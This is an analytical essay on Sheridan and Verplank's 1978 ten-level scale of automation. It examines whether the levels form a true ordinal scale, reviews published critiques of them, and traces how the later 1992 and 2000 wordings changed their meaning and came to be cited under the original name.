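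Filtering can still be useful. Inagaki described how aircraft designers delay the fire warning if an engine catches fire late in the take-off run. The bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches 400 feet, for example, or until 25 seconds after V1. It is already too late to stop when the fire starts, and an alarm might lead pilots under pressure to try, so the designers remove that option.

In the battery example, the computer could show the five welds and add "one more would leave less than 30%". This would take very little capacity even on a slow link, and the operator could ask for the details. A more drastic remedy is the variation in the 1978 footnote, in which the operator types the options. The computer then selects one, but only from actions the operator already finds acceptable.

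### Who raises the matter

The scale also seems to assume, as Johnson and colleagues inferred, that the person starts the exchange. This assumption suits an undersea arm, because the computer has nothing to decide until an operator brings the arm to a nut and asks for help with it.

It doesn't suit a warning system such as TCAS, which acts before the pilots ask for anything. They may not know another aircraft is near. The right to approve or refuse is no use to someone who doesn't know there is a decision to make, so the power to raise a matter is separate from the powers the six behaviour elements describe.

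Always relying on the person to request the computer's help also has a practical drawback. In a passage that Inagaki quoted, William Rouse, who worked on computer aids for pilots, pointed out that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with enough time to instruct and supervise the computer could probably have done the job without it.

Experiments that Inagaki reviewed gave mixed evidence on whether the person or the computer should decide when to automate a task. In one, people did several tasks at once and could hand a target-tracking task to the computer. They managed another task more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to hand over the tracking. But other experiments suggested that the computer should take the initiative when the workload might change suddenly. Tired people were also less likely to switch on the automation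 when they were supposed to use it.

These results suggest that the assumption was fairly safe for the work the MIT group had in mind, where a trained operator worked slowly through a job and could take breaks. It is riskier for a busy operator with several machines. The computer then has to recognise when the person needs help, and Sheridan doubted that anyone could measure an operator's workload quickly and reliably enough for this. He also asked how long the automation should wait before taking control.

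## Do the ten levels form a single ordered scale?

The ten levels are in a sensible order, but they don't measure a single quantity. As long as the computer's list of options is complete, no level gives the person more power over the action than the level below it. But some steps leave that power unchanged, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards. The order holds only for one decision at a time.

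### Testing the order

An ordinal scale ranks things by one attribute. Any two things must either differ in rank or tie, and if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. The gaps between ranks don't have to be equal. On the Mohs scale of hardness, where each mineral can scratch the ones below it, diamond is at 10 and corundum at 9, but diamond is several times as hard.

The obvious attribute for the 1978 scale to measure is the operator's authority, the power to make an action happen or to prevent it. Counting the unwanted actions that go ahead gives a rough measure of the power to prevent. Suppose the computer would choose an action the operator doesn't want on 100 occasions, and the operator's reply reaches it in time on 95 of them. At levels 1 to 4, none of these actions goes ahead, because the operator would have to start them. None goes ahead at level 5 either, because the computer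 waits for approval. At level 6, the five for which the reply is late go ahead. From level 7 upwards, the operator can't stop any of them.

By this measure, the ten levels have only three different values. An ordinal scale can have ties, so this doesn't break the order, but it means that something other than the power to prevent an action must separate most of the levels:

| Step up | What changes | Does the person lose power over the action? |
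|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The computer finds the options | Only if the list is incomplete and the person has to choose from it |
| 2 to 3 | The computer recommends one | No, because the person can ignore the recommendation |
| 3 to 4 | The computer selects one | Yes, the person can refuse it but can't choose another |
| 4 to 5 | The computer starts the action after approval | Slightly, because the computer now controls the exact moment |
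| 5 to 6 | A veto replaces approval | Yes, silence no longer prevents the action |
| 6 to 7 | The veto disappears | Yes, the person can't prevent the action at all |
| 7 to 8 | The computer reports only on request | No |
| 8 to 9 | The computer reports only if it decides to | No |
| 9 to 10 | The computer decides whether to act | Yes, the person can't be sure that the job will get done |

The step from approval to veto passes the test most clearly. An operator whose approval is required can block any action they could block with a veto. The action is also blocked if the link fails or the operator is away from the screen, and so couldn't send a veto.

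Levels 7 to 9 are also in order, but by how much the person is sure to find out, which is not quite the same as how much control the person has over the reports. Suppose an operator supervises six vehicles, each of which makes 100 small decisions an hour. At level 7, the operator gets 600 reports an hour, or one every six seconds. At level 8, the operator can ask about only the few that matter, and so controls the reporting but is no longer guaranteed to hear about everything. At level 9, the operator has neither that control nor that guarantee.

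Reporting requirements also make the order slightly inconsistent between levels 6 and 7. The original level 6 included notice before the action but no report afterwards, while the later wordings of level 7 require a report. An operator whose system moves from level 6 to level 7 therefore loses a warning and gains a report. If a vehicle tries to cut a rope and the cutter jams, the operator is sure to hear about the plan at level 6 and about the result at level 7.

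Rules outside the machine can reverse the order. If a company requires its operators to carry out whatever the computer selects, the system is still nominally at level 4, because the operator starts every action. But an operator at level 6 who can veto freely and has plenty of time to do so has more real authority.

### Combinations that the levels leave out

The scale's ten levels also cover only a small share of the possible arrangements. Either the person or the computer can do each of three tasks (getting the options, selecting one and starting the action), which gives eight ways to divide them. The person starts the action in four of these. In the other four, the designer can also choose whether the computer needs the person's approval, allows a veto or does neither, and whether it reports always, on request or at its own discretion. Those four therefore yield 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations,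 which brings the total to 40.

Levels 2 and 3 differ only in the recommendation, so levels 1 to 4 cover three of the four combinations in which the person starts the action. Levels 5 to 10 cover at most nine of the other 36, even if levels 5 and 6 each count as allowing all three kinds of report. The ten levels therefore omit at least 28 combinations. Twelve of these would rarely be useful, because the person would approve or veto their own selection, but the other 16 are more plausible.

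A computer could act without approval on options that a person supplied. Before a storm, for example, an operator might list three safe places to park the arm and let the computer move it to the nearest one if the current rises. This looks like level 7 or above, because the computer acts without asking. But it can do only what the operator has already accepted, so the operator is about as well protected from unwanted actions as at level 5. The footnote to the 1978 table allowed for options that the person typed in, but such a system has no natural position on the scale.

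The scale also has no level at which the person selects the action and the computer starts it. An operator might tell the computer to close a valve once the pressure falls below a certain value. The computer then controls the timing, as at level 5, but the person has made the choice, as at level 1.

Some airlines ran into this problem when they wrote levels of automation into their cockpit policies. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, several airlines tried rigid definitions and concluded that they had "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch on the autopilot, which steers the aircraft, independently of the autothrottle, which controls engine power. An aircraft with both on is more automated than one with either alone,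 but neither alone obviously ranks above the other. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

The 40 combinations form a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked. The ten levels are roughly one path through this order. A designer can usually tell which of two systems on the path gives the computer more control, but most of the combinations are not on it.

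The six behaviour elements also can't describe a computer that blocks a person's action, because only the person can approve. Shneiderman (2020) gives several examples of such machines in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test. The person chooses and starts the action, as at level 1, but the machine can block it.

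Rating each function separately would avoid much of this trouble. A 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment recommended separate ratings for four functions (generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option), according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. But four ratings are harder to remember than one, and researchers in surgical robotics soon simplified them into a single scale from 0 to 5.

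### A job with five decisions

The title of the 1978 table restricted it to a single decision, and a short job shows why this matters. Suppose an undersea vehicle has to replace an anode, a block of zinc that corrodes in place of a platform's steel. Removing the old one takes five steps:

| Step | Arrangement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an anode | The computer lists the worn ones and the operator picks one | 2 |
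| Fetch the cutter | The computer fetches it when the job requires it, then reports | 7 |
| Position the hand | The operator decides where to put it and steers it there | 1 |
| Cut the anode free | The computer picks a place to cut and waits for approval | 5 |
| Set the grip force | The computer adjusts it without consulting or informing anyone | 10 |

The average level is 25 / 5 = 5. At level 5, the computer selects an action and waits for approval, which is true only of the cut. The maximum is 10, which suggests a fully independent machine, but the operator chose the anode, positioned the hand and approved the cut.

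If the arrangements for the last two steps were swapped, the computer would cut without consulting anyone but ask for approval of the grip force. The average would still be 5 and the maximum 10, but the computer could cut through a hydraulic line by mistake while the operator was busy approving grip settings. No summary of the five numbers can show this difference, because it depends on which number belongs to which step.

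The average is also unreliable because nobody knows how far apart the levels are. Another design with all five steps at level 6 would average 6 and look more automated than the original. But only the order of the levels has any meaning, so someone could just as well number the top level 20. The original design would then average 7 and look more automated than the other one.

Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, criticised the six levels of driving automation for the same reason. Their numbers imply equal intervals, as if level 3 were two steps better than level 1, which Hancock considered false and potentially very misleading.

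The average also depends on how finely someone divides the job. If the computer adjusts the grip 20 times and each adjustment counts as a decision, the job has 24 decisions and the average rises to about 9, even though the machine hasn't changed.

Giving the level of each part of a system is more informative than giving one level for the whole. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the 2000 wording of the levels to classify software that helps people explore data with charts. One system had parts at different levels, including a simplified module that suggested only a single next step. The reviewers found only five of the ten levels across all systems. At the highest level they found, the system acted by itself and then informed the person.

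### The objections of 2011

Johnson and colleagues argued that levels were a poor basis for designing teams of people and machines. They considered both the original table and the shortened list, and some of their objections apply much more strongly to the list.

Critics have objected that the levels mix "apples and oranges". Besides combining the task with its coordination, the levels put reasoning (getting options), decisions (selecting one) and actions (starting it) on the same scale. Comparing neighbouring levels supports this objection, because the steps between them change quite different things. The best reply is that the original table's separate columns let a designer see which function changed at each step, whereas the shortened list describes only what the computer does. The objection still applies to anyone who reduces a system to one number.

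Johnson and colleagues also doubted that the levels were in order, partly because a computer that finds the options can filter them. One defence of the scale is that it ranks whole arrangements rather than single functions. The computer still finds the options when it starts selecting among them, so the order doesn't depend on whether selecting outranks finding.

This defence works for levels 4 to 7 but not for the lowest levels. If a level 2 system lists only two actions, and a level 3 system lists ten and recommends one, the operator has more choice at level 3. The objection therefore applies to the 1978 table, although a designer can answer it by requiring a complete list of actions. It is stronger against copies of the short list that put "low" and "high" at the ends, because those labels suggest a steady increase in one thing.

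A system's level also depends on how broadly its task is defined, and almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Johnson and colleagues gave the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless-car race run by a US defence research agency. Some cars could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so people might call them semi-autonomous. If the task were to follow an empty road, the same cars would be fully autonomous.

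This is a serious objection to giving a whole car or robot a level, but the 1978 title largely avoids it by limiting the scale to a single "elemental" decision. Johnson and colleagues blamed later researchers for extending the levels to all the activity of complex systems. "Elemental" is still not a precise term, since removing a nut could count as one decision or several. A designer can resolve most of this problem by writing down which decision the level refers to.

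Two systems at the same level can also differ in how well they help the person. At level 5, one computer might display only "cut here?", while another also gives its reasons and confidence. Johnson and colleagues recommended listing what the person and the computer need from each other at every step. To approve an action, for example, the person needs the proposal, the reasoning behind it and a confidence level, while the computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. This objection applies to the original table as well as the short list, because the table specifies that the person must approve an action but not what they need to judge it well.

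Finally, Johnson and colleagues objected that the levels don't help a designer choose among them, so the designer can only build a system, try it, build another and compare the results. Sheridan replied in 2018, as in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Canellas and Haga (2020) reported this reply in *Unsafe At Any Level*, where they criticized the levels of driving automation. Sheridan gave the US government's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that didn't suit their context.

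He had expressed surprise much earlier. Sheridan (2000), in *Function allocation*, wrote that the published descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

These remarks came at least 22 years after the table, but they fit Sheridan and Verplank's description of their report as a review. The lack of guidance is therefore a limitation of the original, but Sheridan and Verplank had not promised any. The 2000 wording can't be defended in the same way, because Sheridan and his co-authors proposed using levels, together with measures of human performance, to evaluate designs.

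The levels would still be useful to designers if performance rose or fell steadily from one to the next, but experiments give little reason to expect this in complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning collected five experiments whose participants were not students and used a rank correlation, which is 1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. For the main task under normal conditions, the correlation was 1 in an experiment with airline pilots and about −0.8 in one where military personnel planned routes for drones. It was zero in the other three, whose participants included air traffic controllers and licensed nuclear operators. A zero meant that the experimenters had found no statistically significant difference, so some of the experiments may have been too small to detect one.

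Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that levels could help to predict performance in simple laboratory tasks. Even in those tasks, though, performance does not always follow the order of the levels. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people and computers generating options together did worse than either did alone. Working together was the middle arrangement, so moving up or down a level could have improved performance.

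Engineers have had similar doubts about the 1978 levels themselves. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger presented them alongside Endsley and Kaber's levels. His technical group had spent five or six meetings considering such scales. He asked whether anyone there found the idea useful. Jamieson, who was in the audience, reports that nobody said yes.

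## How did the wording change, and why did the scale become the standard reference?

The list that most people know as Sheridan and Verplank's, and that writers often credit to their 1978 report, is a later, shorter version. By 1992, Sheridan had cut the original three-page table to ten short phrases about the computer. In 2000, he and two co-authors published nearly the same list in a journal, and that version became the standard reference. The short lists changed the meaning of several levels, mostly the low ones.

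### Level by level

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) gives descriptions of all ten original levels, with page numbers from the 1978 report. Tsamados and colleagues may have changed a word or two, since their level 8 has "informs" where Johnson and colleagues' excerpt has "tells", but the descriptions fit the six behaviour elements. Inagaki reprinted the 1992 wording from Sheridan's book and called it a simplified version of the original. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the 2000 wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Cummings reprinted it, as did Johnson and colleagues.

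In this table, the words in quotation marks are exact and the rest is condensed:

| Level | 1978 scale | 1992 wording | 2000 wording | Change in meaning since 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | Computer offers no assistance and human "must do it all" | Same, but human "must take all decisions and actions" | Large |
| 2 | Computer determines the options | Computer offers a complete set of "action alternatives" | Computer offers a complete set of "decision/action alternatives" | Small: the set now has to be complete |
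| 3 | Computer helps to determine the options and suggests one, which human can ignore | Computer narrows the options down to a few | Same | Large |
| 4 | Computer selects an action, which human may or may not carry out | Computer "suggests one" | Computer "suggests one alternative" | Unclear |
| 5 | Computer selects an action and carries it out if human approves | Computer carries out its suggestion if human approves | Same | None |
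| 6 | Computer selects an action and informs human "in plenty of time to stop it" | Computer allows human "a restricted time to veto" before it acts | Same | The time no longer has to be long enough |
| 7 | Computer does the whole job and informs human what it did | Computer acts, then "necessarily informs" human | Same | None |
| 8 | Computer does the whole job and informs human only if human explicitly asks | Computer informs human afterwards only if human asks | Same | None |
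| 9 | Computer does the whole job and decides what to tell human | Computer informs human afterwards if it decides to | Same | Small |
| 10 | Computer decides whether to do the job and, if it does, whether to tell human | Computer decides everything and acts autonomously, "ignoring the human" | Same | Some: the computer no longer has the choice of reporting |

At level 1 of the 1978 scale, a computer carried out the person's decision, but in the short lists it does nothing. Brooks's nut program therefore fits no level in those lists. It can't be at level 1, because a computer unscrews the nut, or at any higher level, because there the computer offers, suggests or decides something first.

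Kaber and Endsley's rival scale has separate levels for these two arrangements, and their experiment suggests that the difference affects performance. At their "manual control" level, the person does everything. At their "batch processing" level, the person thinks of the options and picks one, and the computer carries it out, much as at level 1 of the 1978 scale. Thirty university students played a game, based on Tulga and Sheridan's, in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. They got to considerably more boxes with batch processing than with manual control. Anyone using this result to choose between "level 1" and a higher level would need to know which version of level 1 was meant.

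At level 3 of the 1978 scale, the computer shows the options and recommends one. The short lists replace this with a level 3 in which the computer cuts the options down to a few. Neither arrangement has a level of its own in the other version.

The change to level 4 is harder to interpret. In the 1978 version, the computer selects one action, and the person either does it or doesn't. "Suggests one alternative" could mean the same, or it could mean that the person is free to pick something else. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a 2023 review of farm robots, uses the second meaning. At its level 4, the robot proposes an action and the human can choose that or another one, which is close to the 1978 level 3.

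The change in wording at level 6 removed a safeguard. The 1978 phrase "in plenty of time to stop it" requires a countdown long enough to use. The later phrase "a restricted time to veto" sets only an upper limit, so even three seconds would qualify. For the vehicle 6,000 metres down, which needed at least 56 seconds, a 20-second countdown would fail the 1978 test but pass the later one.

At level 10 of the 1978 scale, the computer could still choose to report what it had done. In the later wording, it ignores the human. "Ignores" might mean only that the computer doesn't consult anyone, or that it carries on when somebody tells it to stop. The 1978 description doesn't suggest the second meaning.

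The changes between 1992 and 2000 were much smaller, but one introduced a contradiction. The 1992 wording joins levels 7 and 8 with "or", while the 2000 wording, as printed by both Cummings and Johnson et al., uses "and". Under a literal reading of the 2000 wording, the computer necessarily informs the human and also informs the human only if asked. Readers can work out what the list means, but the contradiction shows that most of the lines are not complete definitions and make sense only as the continuation of a sentence that starts further up.

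### What the short lists left out

Later versions first dropped the human column and the arrows. The short lists still mention the human's approval and veto, but mostly as conditions on what the computer does.

The later wording also dropped the person's requests, so the computer "offers" the options without being asked. This made the list less useful for designing the interaction between an operator and an undersea arm. But it made the list easier to apply elsewhere, because many machines, such as the airliner collision warning system TCAS, don't wait for a request.

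The limit to a single decision also disappeared, because it was stated in the original table's title and later lists had new titles. Inagaki's copy of the 1992 wording, for example, is headed "Scale of levels of automation", which does not mention a decision. The 2000 paper then extended automation levels to four kinds of function, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

A photocopier example, which Inagaki borrowed from the 2000 paper, shows how a level came to mean how much of the work the machine does, rather than who makes the decision. Someone who needs five copies of a ten-page document can have the machine sort and staple the copies, have it only sort them, or do both jobs by hand. Inagaki describes these as three different levels of automation in one machine. On the 1978 scale, the decision about what to do is at level 1 in all three cases, because the person chooses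 the mode and presses the start button.

### The same system with different numbers

The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of workshop slides, gives ten levels, which it credits to the 1978 report, and then a "simplified" list of eight. The simplified list merges the two ways of offering several options and leaves out the level at which the computer decides for itself whether to report. Tsamados and colleagues probably had this list in mind when they wrote that the levels were later reduced to eight.

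The slides don't number the simplified list, but counting from the top gives the numbers in the last column below:

| Arrangement | 1978 scale | 1992 and 2000 wordings | Eight-step list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person picks an action and presses a button, and the computer carries it out | 1 | No level fits | No step fits |
| The computer shows three of ten possible actions and the person picks one | 2 | 3 | 2 |
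| The computer shows all ten and recommends one | 3 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| The computer proposes an action and waits for approval | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The computer acts in 20 seconds unless the person stops it, but the person needs 56 | Not 6, and closest to 7 | 6 | 5 |
| The computer decides by itself to act, then chooses to report it | 10 | 9 | No step fits |

"Level 5" is the most dangerous number in the table to misread. In any of the ten-level versions, the action goes ahead only if the person approves it, but in the eight-step list it goes ahead unless the person objects. Suppose a company orders an undersea arm "at level 5" and the supplier uses the eight-step list. The arm will work as the company expects while the operator answers every message, but it will move without approval the first time the operator is away from the screen.

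The change in the second row of the table affects published results. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, the 2025 study of data-analysis software, found that 20 of the 36 papers it reviewed described systems that offered the user a few options rather than all of them. These systems are at level 3 in the 2000 wording, which the reviewers used, but at level 2 on the 1978 scale unless they also recommend one of the options. The choice of wording could therefore change the level assigned to more than half of the papers.

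### How the 2000 list took over the 1978 name

In 1997, Kaber and Endsley still described the 1978 scale by its structure, as a way of assigning functions to a human or a computer. They left out the human's requests but made clear that the original scale involved both parties. In 2003, Inagaki distinguished the versions, crediting the idea to Sheridan and Verplank and the wording to Sheridan's 1992 book.

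By 2011, Johnson and colleagues were complaining that people often cited the 1978 work but usually condensed its table, and that frequent use of the short list had made them forget important details. Later papers support this. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* gives two different definitions of level 1. Its text uses the 1978 sense, but in its table, adapted from the 2000 paper, level 1 means that the computer offers no assistance.

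In 2020, Shneiderman captioned a table of the levels "Sheridan-Verplank levels" but cited the 2000 paper as its source. A later version of his paper kept the same caption. He also wrote that critics had suggested refinements to Sheridan and Verplank's levels, and gave as an example the four stages in the 2000 paper, which Sheridan also co-wrote.

Ordinary citation habits probably explain most of this. One writer copies the list from the 2000 paper and credits that paper. The next wants to credit the original source, sees that the idea dates to 1978, and adds or substitutes the 1978 reference without checking its table. Each step seems reasonable, but together they attach a 1978 reference to words that Sheridan wrote later.

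The 2000 paper is also far better known. Matthew Johnson, who led the 2011 critique, and colleagues counted 2,211 citations of it in May 2017, three times as many as the 1978 report had. The report still had more than 700, a lot for a technical report to the Navy about mechanical arms, though many of the people who cited it had presumably never seen it.

### Mistakes in the copies

Cummings wrote that the levels-of-automation (LOA) framework "was later expanded to include 10 LOAs", but the 1978 table already had ten levels. Someone who knows the ten lines from the 2000 paper could easily make this mistake, and Cummings did credit the list itself correctly. A reader who also sees Tsamados and colleagues' remark about the reduction to eight might conclude that the scale grew to ten levels and then shrank again.

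Some copies mix wording from different versions of the scale. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, from 2015, has a figure adapted from Sheridan and Verplank. Its lowest level, "the computer offers no assistance", comes from the later lists. At its highest level, the computer carries out the task and decides whether to tell the human, which is close to the 1978 description. Most of the ten levels in the Aerospace Corporation's slides follow the 1978 report fairly closely, but level 1 is "no automation".

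A worse case is the summary of the 2000 paper on Andrew Clark's website. Its first four levels are recognisable, but at level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation "if the human does not intervene", which is a veto, whereas the 2000 paper requires the human's approval. Level 6 is correctly a veto with a time limit, but level 7 is another veto, in which the computer acts if the human doesn't respond quickly. Acting first and reporting afterwards therefore moves from level 7 to level 8. At level 9, the computer does everything with "minimal or no human involvement", and the summary omits the distinction between reporting on request and reporting at the computer's discretion.

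The summary therefore gives three levels to the veto and none to approval, so a system that requires approval fits none of its levels. A reader would have no reason to suspect the omission, because the summary reads smoothly and its numbers still rise from manual to automatic.

### Why this scale?

The 2000 list's brevity must have helped. It has fewer than 100 words, so it fits on a slide or in one column of a journal, and a reader can understand it in a minute without knowing anything about undersea robot arms.

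The numbering also helped the scale become the standard reference. "Level 6" is easier to write than "a system in which the computer acts unless the person objects in time", and reviewers could use the numbers to sort papers into categories. A scale from 1 to 10 looks like a measurement, though it isn't one, and this appeals to engineers, who like clear criteria, preferably quantitative ones. Cummings thought that the levels, although imperfect, had helped engineers picture the range of possible designs and had given them a language for discussing rival approaches.

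Brevity and numbering can't fully explain why Sheridan's list became the standard, because Kaber and Endsley's scale also had ten numbered levels and fitted into a small table with four columns. One disadvantage of their scale was that readers had to look across the columns to learn who does what under labels such as "rigid system" and "blended decision making." Sheridan's wording, such as "executes that suggestion if the human approves," can be understood without a table. His list was also several years older, or nearly twenty years older counting the 1978 original.

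The table was one small part of a long, obscure 1978 technical report on undersea vehicles, so someone who wanted to reprint the levels in the 2000s would naturally have turned to a recent journal article instead. The report's obscurity explains why the later wording replaced the earlier one, but not why the scale became popular.

Sheridan's own reprintings probably did the most to make the scale the standard reference. He put a short version in his 1992 book and helped to put another in the 2000 paper, which offered designers a method for deciding what to automate. He printed the levels again in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, where he credited them to the 1978 report. Because he kept publishing the scale in new words under the old name, it is understandable that other people treated the versions as the same. Oddly, Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people took the levels dates from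 2000, the year the most famous version appeared.

After that, the scale spread partly because it was already widely used. Shneiderman noted that many articles and textbooks, including his own textbook, repeated the one-dimensional view of automation. Johnson and colleagues found the scale's influence in later research on robots that change their degree of independence while working, and on people and computers that take turns leading. Opponents also had to start from the scale, so every criticism reprinted or cited it again. According to Shneiderman, a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

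### Recent uses

Writers still apply the scale to machines that did not exist in 1978, and they disagree about what to call it and whom to credit. The 2025 review of data-analysis software credits only the 2000 paper, which is correct for the wording the review uses. One of its examples is a program that groups documents by topic. The program proposes merging or splitting groups, then makes the change and updates its models if the user clicks "accept". The reviewers describe this as acting upon human approval, which is level 5 in every ten-level version. The 2023 review of farm robots also credits only the 2000 paper. It applies the ten levels to choosing and carrying out an action, but not to gathering or analysing information.

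*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, from May 2024, renames the scale "Sheridan's Autonomy Levels Classification". The new name omits Verplank, Parasuraman and Wickens, and replaces "automation" with "autonomy". At level 10 in this version, the machine acts "without informing the user", whereas in the 1978 version the computer could choose to report to the user.

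*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust from April 2024, says that automation has ten levels, running from level 0 to level 10, although that range contains eleven. The zero may have come from the levels of driving automation, which start at 0 for a car with no automation. It creates another ambiguity at the bottom of the scale, because a reader can no longer tell whether level 1 means a fully manual system or the first step above one.

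Tsamados and colleagues cited the source more carefully than the other writers did. They credited the scale to Sheridan and Verplank, used the 1978 descriptions and gave page numbers. They were interested in how people can control foundation models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of data for many uses. The original scale suited their purpose because they wanted to examine the assumption that a person controls a machine as a supervisor controls a subordinate.

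Tsamados and colleagues concluded that this assumption fits foundation models badly. People steer these models mainly through written instructions, so they have to intervene regularly while the system is working, and they can ask for almost anything. Tsamados and colleagues preferred to treat control as something that people and machines produce together. They also thought the scale had lost relevance even for its creators, although it remained popular and organisations such as the US Army had used it.

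### How to cite the scale

Level 1 is the quickest way to tell the versions apart:

- If the human makes the decision and the computer carries it out, credit Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report.
- If the human "must do it all" and the list has ten levels, credit Sheridan's 1992 book.
- If the human "must take all decisions and actions", credit Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 paper.

A writer who prints one of the short lists can add that it derives from the 1978 report, but shouldn't cite the report for the wording. A level number should come with the version and the decision it describes, for example "level 5 in the 2000 wording, for cutting the anode free".
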